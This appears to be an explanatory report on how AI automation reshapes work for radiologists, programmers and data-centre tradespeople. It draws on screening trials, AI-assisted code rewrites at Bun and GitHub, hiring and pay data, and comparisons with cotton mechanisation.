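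The checklist does not fully cover how tellers lost their work. It includes how long a machine will take to learn the remaining task, but customers found a way to bank without the counter, so no machine had to learn to greet a small-business owner there. Forecasts for any job that AI partly automates must therefore also account for whether buyers will keep needing the service that includes the human step. Bessen's branch figures end in 2004, three years before the iPhone, and could not have shown that this need was about to change.

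## Radiologists and image-reading software

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images, and Hinton said it was obvious that AI would do this better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten.

Ten years later, the United States has more radiologists, but not enough to fill the open jobs. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Chicago Booth Review. Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some form, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*.

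Gans, who was in the audience in Toronto, separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depended on the rest of the job, the number of scans and the law, which were outside Hinton's field. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that Hinton now thinks he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected change too soon, but was right about the direction.

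### How much of the job is reading images

A radiologist looks for abnormalities in a scan, checks them against the patient's history, judges how urgent they are, writes a report, discusses it with the treating doctor and signs it. Radiologists also choose the settings for scans, and some perform image-guided procedures.

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) averages the results of two studies in which observers timed this work. One followed 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals, and the other followed a single trainee specialist.

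| Activity | Share of time |
|---|---|
| Performing and interpreting scans | 66.7% |
| Talking to colleagues, other doctors and patients | 11.8% |
| Choosing scan settings | 5.5% |
| Other work | 6.8% |
| Personal time | 9.1% |

Gans repeats a much lower estimate, that diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time. The estimates probably differ because Langlotz's largest category also includes carrying out procedures and writing reports. *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations* estimates that tasks other than reading images, and switching between tasks, can take up to half the working day. So reading images takes somewhere between a third and two-thirds of the time.

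That range is too wide to settle much. If a machine did all the reading and nothing else changed, the number of scans would have to rise by half at the low estimate, or triple at the high one, to keep radiologists' total hours level.

### What the software does to reading time

The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

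| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the third could be, because the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial's main aim was to rule out a rise of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

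The last row comes from interim results by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, who reported a 44% fall in reading workload. Radiologists made about 2.07 readings per woman without AI and 1.15 with it, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, so almost all of the saving came from dropping the second reader. As with the foot gin, the gain depends on what the machine replaces. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading to save.

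Cheaper readings also don't bring in more women by themselves. Sweden invites women for screening every 18 months to two years, whatever a reading costs, so demand for readings will barely respond to price until a government widens the age range. Gommers suggests, in comments reported by AJMC, that the time saved could go to other clinical work and shorten waiting times. That is good for patients and probably harmless for radiologists, but only because radiologists have a backlog of other scans to read.

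Outside screening, the savings are less certain. "In some ways, detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down," Langlotz said in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), because radiologists have to work out which of the software's findings are false. *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, an older study, found that each extra mark from earlier detection software added about 4% to reading time, or five seconds to a two-minute reading.

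Langlotz expects larger time savings from two other kinds of software. One drafts the report, which he assumes will cut interpretation time by 20%. The other clears normal scans without a radiologist, and he assumes it will handle half of mammograms, 40% of ordinary X-rays and 3% of other scans. After including smaller effects, he projects that AI will cut radiologists' hours by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. Many of the inputs are his own estimates because nobody has measured them.

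He also predicts that growth in scanning will more than offset the cut. The size of the growth required makes this doubtful.

| Cut in hours for the same scans | Growth in scans that keeps total hours level |
|---|---|
| 14% | 16% |
| 33% | 49% |
| 49% | 96% |

Langlotz notes that the number of CT, MRI and similar scans nearly doubled in a decade, a growth rate of about 41% in five years. American caseloads as a whole grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or roughly 17% in five years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Growth at either rate would offset the smallest cut but not the central one. Langlotz may still be right that few radiologists will lose their jobs, because he expects hospitals to adopt the tools more slowly than in the model and because unfilled posts would absorb some of the saving.

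### The shortage and its causes

The table below gives American figures. The figures for pay and job advertisements come from Quiroz-Gutierrez, the number of training posts from Gans, and the number of practising radiologists from a Yale study described in Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 38,306 (2022) | Up 12% since 2010 |
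| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.5 (2022) | 11.1 in 2010 |
| Training posts on offer | 1,208 (2025) | Up 4% in a year, to a record |
| Average pay | $571,000 (2025) | Up 9% in a year |
| Open job advertisements | 7,469 (May 2026) | 1,470 of them open for over 60 days |

The number of radiologists has grown modestly. About two-thirds of the increase only kept up with population growth, and caseloads grew much faster. The long-run rise in pay is also smaller after inflation. Gans quotes a slightly earlier average of $520,000, which was 48% above the 2015 level, but consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period. Employment in radiology is officially projected to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

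Radiologists' pay has held up partly because newcomers can't enter the field as easily as they could enter hand weaving. Specialist training in radiology takes five or six years in the United States. Training posts grew by a third while the number of practising radiologists grew by 12%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Part of that gap must be due to people still in training.

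Researchers disagree about how much of the shortage comes from radiologists leaving. The Yale team wants hospitals to both reduce departures and add training posts. But Andrew Rosenkrantz and Ryan Cummings examined Medicare bills from 2019 to 2024 and found that radiologists leave at a lower rate than other health workers. AuntMinnie's *Attrition isn't to blame for radiologist shortage in U.S.* reports that they concluded departures are not a main cause of the shortage.

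Growth in demand is a better explanation. Americans are getting older, more of them have health insurance, and doctors order more scans. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* describes projections that account for population growth, ageing and departures from the workforce, among other things. Over 30 years, the supply of radiologists grows by 26% and the use of imaging by 17% to 27%. Because the two grow at similar rates, today's gap would persist. Britain has the same problem under a very different payment system. Its demand for CT and MRI scans grew by 8% in 2024 and its radiology workforce by 4.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *NHS spent £1.4B on radiologist shortage fixes in 5 years*. In 2025 nearly a million scan results in England took longer than a month.

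AI may have increased demand for radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that AI tools have made images cheaper and faster to produce, and Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) suggests that radiologists are in demand because working with AI made them more effective. Neither article measures these effects. In the cotton mechanism, automating a step lowers the price and buyers buy more. But insurers pay for most American scans, so few patients would notice a cheaper reading. Faster results could still lead doctors to order more scans, though backlogs of a month or more give little sign that results are faster. AI also creates some work directly, by finding things nobody was looking for. Langlotz assumes that this adds 2% to the time spent interpreting CT scans and X-rays.

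No study seems to isolate AI's effect on the demand for radiologists. One could compare hospitals that adopted the software early with similar ones that adopted it late, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with cities that switched to dial telephones. Radiology shows that demand for a job can survive the automation of some of its tasks, but without such a comparison we can't tell whether AI raised demand for radiologists.

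### Technical limits and legal ones

Most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of image. To cover even part of a day's work, Gans explains, a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models and know what to ask each one. This limit is weakening. In June 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough designation" to two systems that interpret a whole chest X-ray and draft the report (Palmer 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but is not an approval. Another technical problem is that a model's accuracy can change when a clinic buys new equipment or screens a different population.

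Other barriers would remain even if the software were perfect:

- **Payment.** Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.
- **Signature.** Federal law requires a physician to interpret each mammogram and sign the report.
- **Liability.** Courts have not settled who answers for a diagnosis that software misses. Insurers are reluctant to cover automated diagnosis, because one faulty model could harm many patients at once.
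- **Approval.** A developer that retrains an approved model needs a new approval.

Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, told a panel in March 2026, if hospitals took on the regulatory challenge. David Lubarsky, another hospital chief on the panel, said that when his hospital system's AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* also quotes Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, who predicted that any use of AI alone would immediately harm and kill patients.

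Both sides have money at stake, and neither presented much evidence. In the Swedish trial, cancer appeared between screenings in about 15 of every 10,000 women in the AI group, although a radiologist had read every mammogram. Lubarsky's figure therefore probably reflects lower-risk women or a shorter follow-up. In an earlier Swedish study, reported by AuntMinnie in 2023, AI alone read screening mammograms as well as two radiologists did. That result is hard to reconcile with Suhail's prediction. His objection is stronger for CT and MRI scans, where a reader has to look for many more conditions.

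### Reading without a radiologist

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received the first European certificate for software that reports a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist looking at it. The software may do this only for examinations it classes as clearly normal, and only in organised screening of women without symptoms. At least one radiologist still reads the rest. About 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the software could save radiologists a lot of reading, although it will not class every normal mammogram as clearly normal.

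Vara says the obstacle to certification "had little to do with the performance of the algorithms". European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and Vara met this requirement with a system that monitors every clinic and returns a clinic to full human reading if its results drift. People oversee each clinic's results instead of each scan.

The evidence for this arrangement is still indirect. Vara's best-known study followed 461,818 German women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026). But Constantin (2026) notes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the study tested a different mode, in which the software worked alongside radiologists. Vara doesn't expect screening programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, and some national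 guidelines don't yet allow it.

Certification alone doesn't change a profession either. MedImaging's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* (2022) announced software from Oxipit that reports normal chest X-rays by itself. Four years later, radiologists are still scarce.

### Whether the signature is a bottleneck like picking

Unlike the need for cotton pickers, the need for a physician's signature comes from law, so a legislature can remove it. *H.R. 8526* (2026), a bill of less than a page introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, would allow "a machine-learning or artificial intelligence system" to interpret mammograms and would delete the words "signed by the interpreting physician" from the rules on reports. The bill would not change Medicare's payment rules, so a hospital that relied on it could still lose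 its fee.

Rules increasingly limit how much human reading software can save in mammogram screening. With AI, the Swedish programme is already down to 1.15 readings per woman, and it can't go below one if a radiologist must read every scan. Better software could save little more unless that rule changed. For most CT and MRI scans, a change in the law would have little immediate effect, because no software can yet replace the whole reading.

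The rule has a reason behind it, since patients and courts want someone to be accountable for a missed cancer, and shared responsibility is one thing that makes a job hard to split. But Vara's monitoring system shows that someone could be accountable for the results without reading each scan. A signature rule also protects radiologists' jobs better than their hours. If software drafts a report and the radiologist only checks and signs it, the hospital could obey the law with, say, half as much of the radiologist's time for that scan.

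Doctors who ignored Hinton and began training in 2016 qualified by about 2022, during a shortage of radiologists. Those who begin in 2026 will qualify in 2031 or 2032, just after Langlotz's five-year projection ends. Software can already largely read normal mammograms. The new trainees' prospects depend more on how soon it can read CT scans and whether insurers will still pay only for a physician's reading.

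## Programmers and AI that writes code

AI can now write most kinds of computer program, whereas it can read only some kinds of scan without a radiologist. If writing code is the step that has become cheap, the remaining steps are deciding what to build, specifying it, reviewing the code, testing it, releasing it and answering for failures. Programmers already did most of this work before AI. If programming follows the same pattern as cotton, demand for this work should grow as code gets cheaper.

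### Two large rewrites

Bun is a program that runs software written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing this caused crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026.

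1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. He tried the method on three files.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at once on 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections.
4. More rounds fixed the errors that stopped the program from running, then the failing tests.

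Two minutes into the third step, the copies began overwriting each other's work. Sumner had their instructions changed, then restarted the copies. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output and correcting the process instead of the code.

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, did something similar with the program that runs its AI assistant, Copilot. The engineer who led the work describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). The details below also come from *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026), InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) and *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program, which someone must approve before it is added.

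| | Bun | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | About 780,000 lines | More than 800,000 lines |
| Time taken | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of AI use | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A team for a year or two |
| How the code went in | All at once | 128 pull requests, while releases continued |
| Main checks | AI reviewers and automated tests | Human reviewers and automated tests |

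Both accounts come from companies that sell AI coding tools, and Sumner works for Anthropic. But Bun's new code runs in a widely used product. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, inspected his copy of Anthropic's coding tool and found that it contained the unreleased version of Bun.

Bun's port produced about nine times as many lines a day as GitHub's, which put its changes through human reviewers in stages. This fits the idea that writing code is no longer what limits a project's speed. But the two projects also used different AI models and started from different languages, which could also explain the gap.

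### Whether review became the bottleneck

The change that Sumner approved added 1,009,272 lines. Assuming a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 3,400 hours, or 84 working weeks, to read it. If a human had been required to read every line, review would have been by far the slowest step.

Sumner avoided this by relying on AI reviewers and tests. Each reviewing copy of Claude saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer found code that handed a piece of memory to another program and then released it too early. The code had passed Rust's checks and looked plausible. Bun also had an unusually thorough set of tests, which made more than a million checks on some operating systems. The tests were written in a different language from Bun itself, so they worked on the new version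 unchanged.

By July, people had found 19 things that the port had broken, about one for every 40,000 lines of new code. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently, and a human reader could easily have missed the difference too.

People still did some checking. Sumner made sure the tests were really running, tried the program himself and decided when to merge the code. Automated testing has since found more bugs. Claude proposes fixes and humans review them, a process that had produced only about 15 pull requests by July. At GitHub, colleagues reviewed the port, but Jovanović points out that no human read all 800,000 lines.

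Review is therefore a weaker bottleneck than picking was, since a company can release code that nobody has read but a planter could not sell unpicked cotton. In most industries, no law requires a programmer to sign off on code the way American law requires a radiologist to sign a mammogram report. Demirer and colleagues would predict this outcome, since in their model a person checks only the end of a chain of AI steps, however long the chain is. The main limit on releasing unread code is how much damage a mistake would do and who would have to pay for it.

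#### Everyday programming

Translating an existing program is unusually well suited to AI. The old version defines what the new one should do, so nobody has to decide what to build, and tests can compare the two. Most programming lacks one or both of these advantages.

Microsoft has published figures from a more ordinary setting, the shared code behind its .NET programming tools. Over ten months from May 2025, an AI agent wrote 878 of 3,960 pull requests. The agent's pull requests succeeded 67.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for those from Microsoft staff. At those rates, reviewers had to look at 147 pull requests from the agent to get 100 usable ones, but only 115 from staff. Microsoft warns that the two groups are not comparable, since people choose which tasks to give the agent. The figures also come from older models. But they show how AI can create review work: it adds pull requests,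 and a larger share of them fail.

A team can soon have more proposals than it can read. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026), about another Microsoft product, advertises a day on which nine engineers had 1,211 pull requests. If they had shared the reviewing and done nothing else for eight hours, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each request.

Neil Thompson, who runs a research group on AI and work at MIT, argues in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026) that more code does not necessarily mean more finished software. Bun is an example. Sumner merged the new version on 14 May, and Anthropic's coding tool began using it on 17 June. On 19 July Willison found that the latest standard release was still the old one from May, although people could install a test version. The new version had taken 11 days to write and had then been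 checked for more than two months, although AI did much of the checking too.

Controlled experiments are better evidence than a company's account of its own project. In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is poor evidence about today's tools, because the experiment used tools from early 2025. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because the estimates of how long Bun and Copilot would have taken without AI also come from the engineers who did the work.

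#### Older software

Microsoft wants to remove a billion lines of older code by 2030, and a job advertisement gave the goal as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". At that rate, the task would take one engineer about 83 years, or a team of about 20 four years. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a program of several million lines in months. He worries that board members in government and finance will believe this is possible.

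Sumner's port exceeded Microsoft's target rate, so that rate is possible. But Sumner knew the program thoroughly and had a test for almost everything it did. If a bank's payment system is forty years old and its original programmers have retired, someone must first work out what it is supposed to do. For such systems, specifying and testing could take most of the time, and the cotton comparison fits them better.

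### How much more software people will buy

Cheaper code has led companies to start projects they would previously have rejected. GitHub's summary of its port states that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on the port and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Engineer's Codex lists other recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. Shopify is replacing one shared mobile codebase with separate ones for Apple and Android phones, so it will have more code to maintain.

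None of these projects took work from programmers who would otherwise have done the rewriting. They created some human work, because people had to supervise and test them, which is the cotton mechanism on a small scale.

It is harder to say whether such projects could make up for the work AI saves elsewhere. Three engineers work about 750 days in a year. Suppose, as a guess, that Bun's port took 11 days of Sumner's time and then 40 days of human checking. A company that would have paid for such a rewrite anyway would now need 51 days of human work instead of 750, so the number of rewrites would have to grow about fifteenfold to keep total hours level. Demand for rewrites may also run out fairly quickly, because a company that has moved its program to a better language has little reason to move it again the next year.

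New products could be a larger source of demand, but the rewrites can't be used to measure it. Both ports were done for the companies' own use, and most users would notice only that a program was faster or crashed less often. Estimating a price elasticity requires knowing how much more software outside customers buy when it becomes cheaper. Counts of lines or pull requests don't measure that, since AI can increase both without increasing sales.

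The table applies the two-task model to producing a piece of software. Writing code takes 30% of the hours needed, and the other tasks take 70%. These shares are invented, and the model ignores the cost of AI. In the first case AI only writes the code, and in the second it also halves the human time needed for the other tasks.

| Change in human hours | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
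| AI writes the code: hours on other tasks | +20% | +104% |
| AI writes the code: total hours | −16% | +43% |
| AI also halves the other work: hours on other tasks | −15% | +308% |
| AI also halves the other work: total hours | −41% | +186% |

If AI only writes code, hours on the other tasks rise in both columns. Once AI also speeds up reviewing and testing, those hours rise only if demand is elastic. Bun's port shows that AI can already do much of the reviewing. So the forecast for programmers depends heavily on how elastic demand is, which we cannot estimate from the rewrites.

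### Programmers' jobs and other causes

Even if programmer hiring has fallen since 2022, that alone would not show that AI was the cause. Job advertisements for American software developers on the site Indeed roughly doubled between early 2020 and early 2022, and were already falling when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The US central bank had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund software companies that were not yet profitable. Many companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Fortune (2026) also attributes slow hiring of new graduates in 2026 to tariffs, the war in Iran and general uncertainty.

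Differences between age groups are more informative. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older developers held up better. AI could explain this, because beginners spend more of their time on the kind of coding it does well. But a hiring freeze for any reason would also hurt beginners most, since experienced staff already have jobs.

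An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no connection across the whole economy between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is weak evidence about programmers, because an analysis of all occupations could easily miss a change in one.

If the pattern from cotton holds for programmers, pay for people who specify, review and release software should rise faster than pay for similar professionals who use AI less. Growth in the number of software engineers would be weaker evidence, because the job title doesn't show which tasks they do.

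### Junior work that trains seniors

Programmers learn to judge other people's code largely by writing code themselves. If companies stop paying beginners to write it, they may later find too few people who can do the remaining tasks well. The cotton gin did not affect the supply of skilled pickers in this way, because cleaning cotton did not teach anyone to pick it.

The economist Jason Furman set off a debate about this problem in his own profession. He chaired the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which advises the American president, from 2013 to 2017, and had worked there as a junior economist in the 1990s. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), published on 1 November, he estimates that AI could do the short analyses, memos, forecasts and speeches that made up 95% of that junior job. The other 5% was assisting his boss on trips, including finding him a new tie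 after a spill. He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what his staff of 35 did.

Furman does not think seniority itself protects anyone. The chair's job is safe because it consists mostly of meetings, briefings and testimony to Congress. Some economists with decades of experience spend their days on analysis and writing, and he considers them replaceable too. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, another White House office, run meetings and build coalitions, so he thinks most of them are safer than even senior economists at the CEA. By the same reasoning, a junior programmer who spends the day with customers may be safer than a senior one who only writes code.

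He does warn that AI may undermine the way people learn the jobs that remain (Bloomberg, as summarised by the Russian news agency Prime, 2026). If machines do the laborious analysis that once turned junior economists, lawyers and bankers into experts, employers have less reason to hire beginners.

*The Broken Job Ladder* (Zhang, 2026) models this worry. In the model, people can become senior professionals only after doing routine work under supervision. Before AI, firms needed juniors to do this work, so training them cost nothing extra. Once a machine does it more cheaply, a firm that still uses a junior pays the difference as the cost of training.

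Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior programmer costs $100,000 a year and AI can do the same work for $20,000. If training takes three years, the firm pays $240,000 more than it would for AI. It recovers this only if the programmer stays and later produces more than their salary. A rival that spent nothing on training can offer higher pay and hire the trained programmer away. Every firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training, and managers who care mainly about this year's profit have a stronger one. In Zhang's model, firms hire too few juniors and the supply of seniors gradually shrinks.

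Zhang proposes that universities arrange short placements in which students do useful work for a firm while learning judgment. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) raises the same concern, arguing that today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who learned their trade before it existed.

Claudia Sahm, a former colleague of Furman's at the CEA, disputes the claim that junior staff are mainly cheap labour. She argues that the CEA's most important work is stopping bad ideas, which AI models often fail to point out. In her experience, people who have not yet absorbed every doctrine of economics are often the best at noticing that something is wrong, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports. She also recalls a project on why so many Americans could not find $400 in an emergency. She thinks AI would have processed the data faster, but nobody had an answer for it to reproduce.

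Casey Mulligan, another economist who worked at the CEA, reports that AI tools he built in two federal offices helped increase demand for economists. The inference predicts this kind of effect, but this is one person's account of his own tools.

A shortage of trained senior programmers would help those who already have the skills, whereas an influx of newcomers hurt hand weavers. Programmers with ten years' experience in 2026 could benefit if few beginners follow them. But their advantage would shrink if AI could do senior work before the shortage arrived.

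### How long the remaining tasks will last

A century and a half passed between Whitney's gin and the factory-built mechanical picker because cleaning fibre and finding open bolls on a living plant are different engineering problems. With software, the same AI model can write code and review it, so automating review did not require a separate invention. Microsoft's experiment with its coding agent began in May 2025, and a year later copies of Claude were reviewing every line of Bun's new code.

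Testing has moved almost as fast, and AI companies report progress on larger parts of their own work. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, by itself from rather vague instructions. Anthropic estimated in mid-2026 that humans made less than a tenth of the decisions about the direction of its research. Counting decisions can mislead, though, because one choice about what to study may matter more than a hundred about how to run the experiments. Anthropic also limited its claim about Claude's abilities to incremental work between major advances.

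In July 2026, whole research projects were still too hard for AI agents because, although they could do the engineering that AI research requires, they struggled with other critical parts of the work. Evaluators gave a second model the same test, and it failed in the same ways.

This is early evidence that some of the remaining tasks still needed people in mid-2026, at least in research. It is weaker evidence about ordinary software, because a useful product rarely needs a new scientific idea.

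## Human work in building data centres and preparing training data

AI models run in data centres, which people still build largely by hand. People also produce some of the examples from which models learn. Producing AI directly creates demand for both kinds of work, much as producing lint created demand for picking, so both resemble cotton picking more closely than programming or radiology does.

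### Who builds a data centre

A data centre is a warehouse-like building filled with computers, with a very large electricity supply and cooling equipment. Labourers and heavy-equipment operators prepare the site. Electricians install the power supply, backup generators and wiring, while pipefitters and welders install the cooling pipes. Once the building is open, a small group of technicians replaces faulty equipment and keeps the power and cooling running.

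In Virginia, the state with the most data centres, a data centre building takes 12 to 18 months to put up. Companies told JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, that about 1,500 people are on site at the busiest point. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, half of them on contract. If an average of half the peak number work on site over 15 months, construction takes about 940 worker-years, which is about as much as those 50 workers would do in 19 years.

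Larger sites also employ many more people during construction than afterwards. Salon (2026) reports that Meta has 5,000 people building a data centre in Louisiana and expects to employ 500 there when it is complete.

George Mason University (2026) estimates that Virginia has an average of roughly 59,000 data-centre construction workers. Crews can move to another building when they finish one, so their work lasts as long as companies keep starting new ones.

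### Jobs and pay in 2026

American spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, almost double the rate a year earlier, according to *Data center boom stays red-hot* (Peck, 2026). That was about 5% of all American construction spending, based on the total of $2,168.8 billion in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, December 2025* (2026). Oxford Economics had expected the share to reach 4.5% in 2030.

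The official employment figures don't separate data centres from other buildings. The closest category is nonresidential specialty trade contractors, the firms that wire and plumb data centres, factories and offices. The table's figures come from Osmonbekov (2026), *Millennials waiting on starter homes got more bad news Friday*, and the pay figures come from the accounting firm KPMG's analysis of federal data.

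| Measure | Group closest to data centres | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Change in jobs, year to November 2026 | Nonresidential trade contractors: +80,600 | Residential trade contractors: −27,800 |
| Rise in pay, year to early 2026 | Nonresidential electrical contractors: 6.7% | Residential electrical contractors: 2.6% |
| Yearly rise in weekly pay, early 2024 to early 2026 | Electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists in the 12 states building most data centres: nearly 7% | All industries nationwide: about 4% |

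The gap between the two groups of electrical contractors is the widest since at least 2000. Jobs and pay rose together, so demand for these workers must have grown faster than supply.

Job growth is still modest for such a large increase in spending. A trade body's rule of thumb, quoted by Briefly, is that each extra $1 billion of construction spending creates demand for 3,450 jobs. Data-centre spending rose by about $51 billion in a year, which by this rule should have created about 176,000 jobs. Nonresidential trade contractors added fewer than half that many across all types of building. Some of the spending went on higher pay and materials, some of the jobs were at other kinds of firm, and other construction was shrinking.

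### New jobs or workers drawn from elsewhere

Even if every job lost in housing meant a worker moved to a data centre or another nonresidential site, those moves would fill only about a third of the 80,600 jobs added. Other workers, including new entrants to the trades, must have filled the rest. But the count does not measure how many electricians left office or hospital projects for data centres, because these jobs are all in the same category. Fortune (2026) reports a union official's estimate that data centres account for at least 40% of the hours worked by union building trades in central Ohio.

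Homebuilders notice the competition for workers. In September, an average of 47% reported labour shortages across nine trades, a higher share than during the housing boom of 2004–2006, although they were starting far fewer homes. But Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, attributes the fall in homebuilding mostly to high mortgage rates and house prices.

Shortage figures for the whole construction industry are a poor measure of demand from data centres. Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that construction would need 349,000 net new workers in 2026, but ENR's *Construction’s Labor ‘Relief’ Masks Structural Risk as Demand Cools* notes that this was the group's lowest estimate since 2021. Much of the need came from retirements. Unemployment in construction was 3.6% in October, against 4.1% across all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction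 Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026).

#### What happens to a county

In the first version of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (May 2026), Dany Bahar and Greg Wright reported that a county's first large data centre raised construction employment by 11% and average wages by about 3%. They compared these counties with others that had similar employment trends but no large data centre.

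Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* revises earlier results by using places where a company had announced a data centre and then cancelled it as the comparison. Companies choose sites with cheap land, power and recent growth, so cancelled sites are a better guide to what would have happened without a data centre. The revised results show no change in wages and a rise of 2% to 5% in home prices. Growth in data processing and telecommunications implies roughly 100 to 200 extra jobs in a typical county.

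A separate county study in Fortune (2026) found that wages rose by 1.1% in the first three years and by about 5% in the longer term. It compared counties with data centres to similar counties without them, so it may have the problem that Bahar and Wright tried to fix.

The revised result does not contradict the pay rises of 2026. Bahar and Wright's data end in 2024, before much of the boom, and electricians can earn more without noticeably raising a county's average wage. In *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) also find that the effect on construction is stronger in the short term.

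### Why developers will pay for scarce electricians

Companies are building data centres because they expect to earn money from AI. Manual work did not cause this boom, but because people do the wiring, some of the spending becomes jobs for electricians. British mills' growing demand for cotton likewise raised demand for pickers.

Skilled tradespeople also benefit because their pay is a small part of the total cost. Construction is roughly 20% of the cost of a data centre, according to Axios (2026), and chips and other equipment make up most of the rest. If their pay is a third of the construction cost (a guess), it is about 7% of the total, so doubling it would make the data centre only about 7% more expensive. A delay, however, leaves expensive chips idle. Simonson says developers therefore pay overtime and cover travel, meals and housing to bring workers in from other parts of the country.

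Electricians keep much of this gain because nobody can replace them quickly. Getting licensed takes four to five years of apprenticeship, according to Quartz. But supply is responding. American building-trades unions took on a record 88,000 apprentices in 2025, according to ENR's *Despite ‘Widespread Industry Disruption,' Unions Report Membership Growth*. Many of them will qualify around 2030.

By then the hardest phase of construction may be over. The chief economist of Associated Builders and Contractors expects approved projects to sustain the growth only for "the next few quarters". Local opposition is also growing. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a count cited by the University of Florida. Electricians can move to other building work if the boom ends, but they would probably lose the extra pay.

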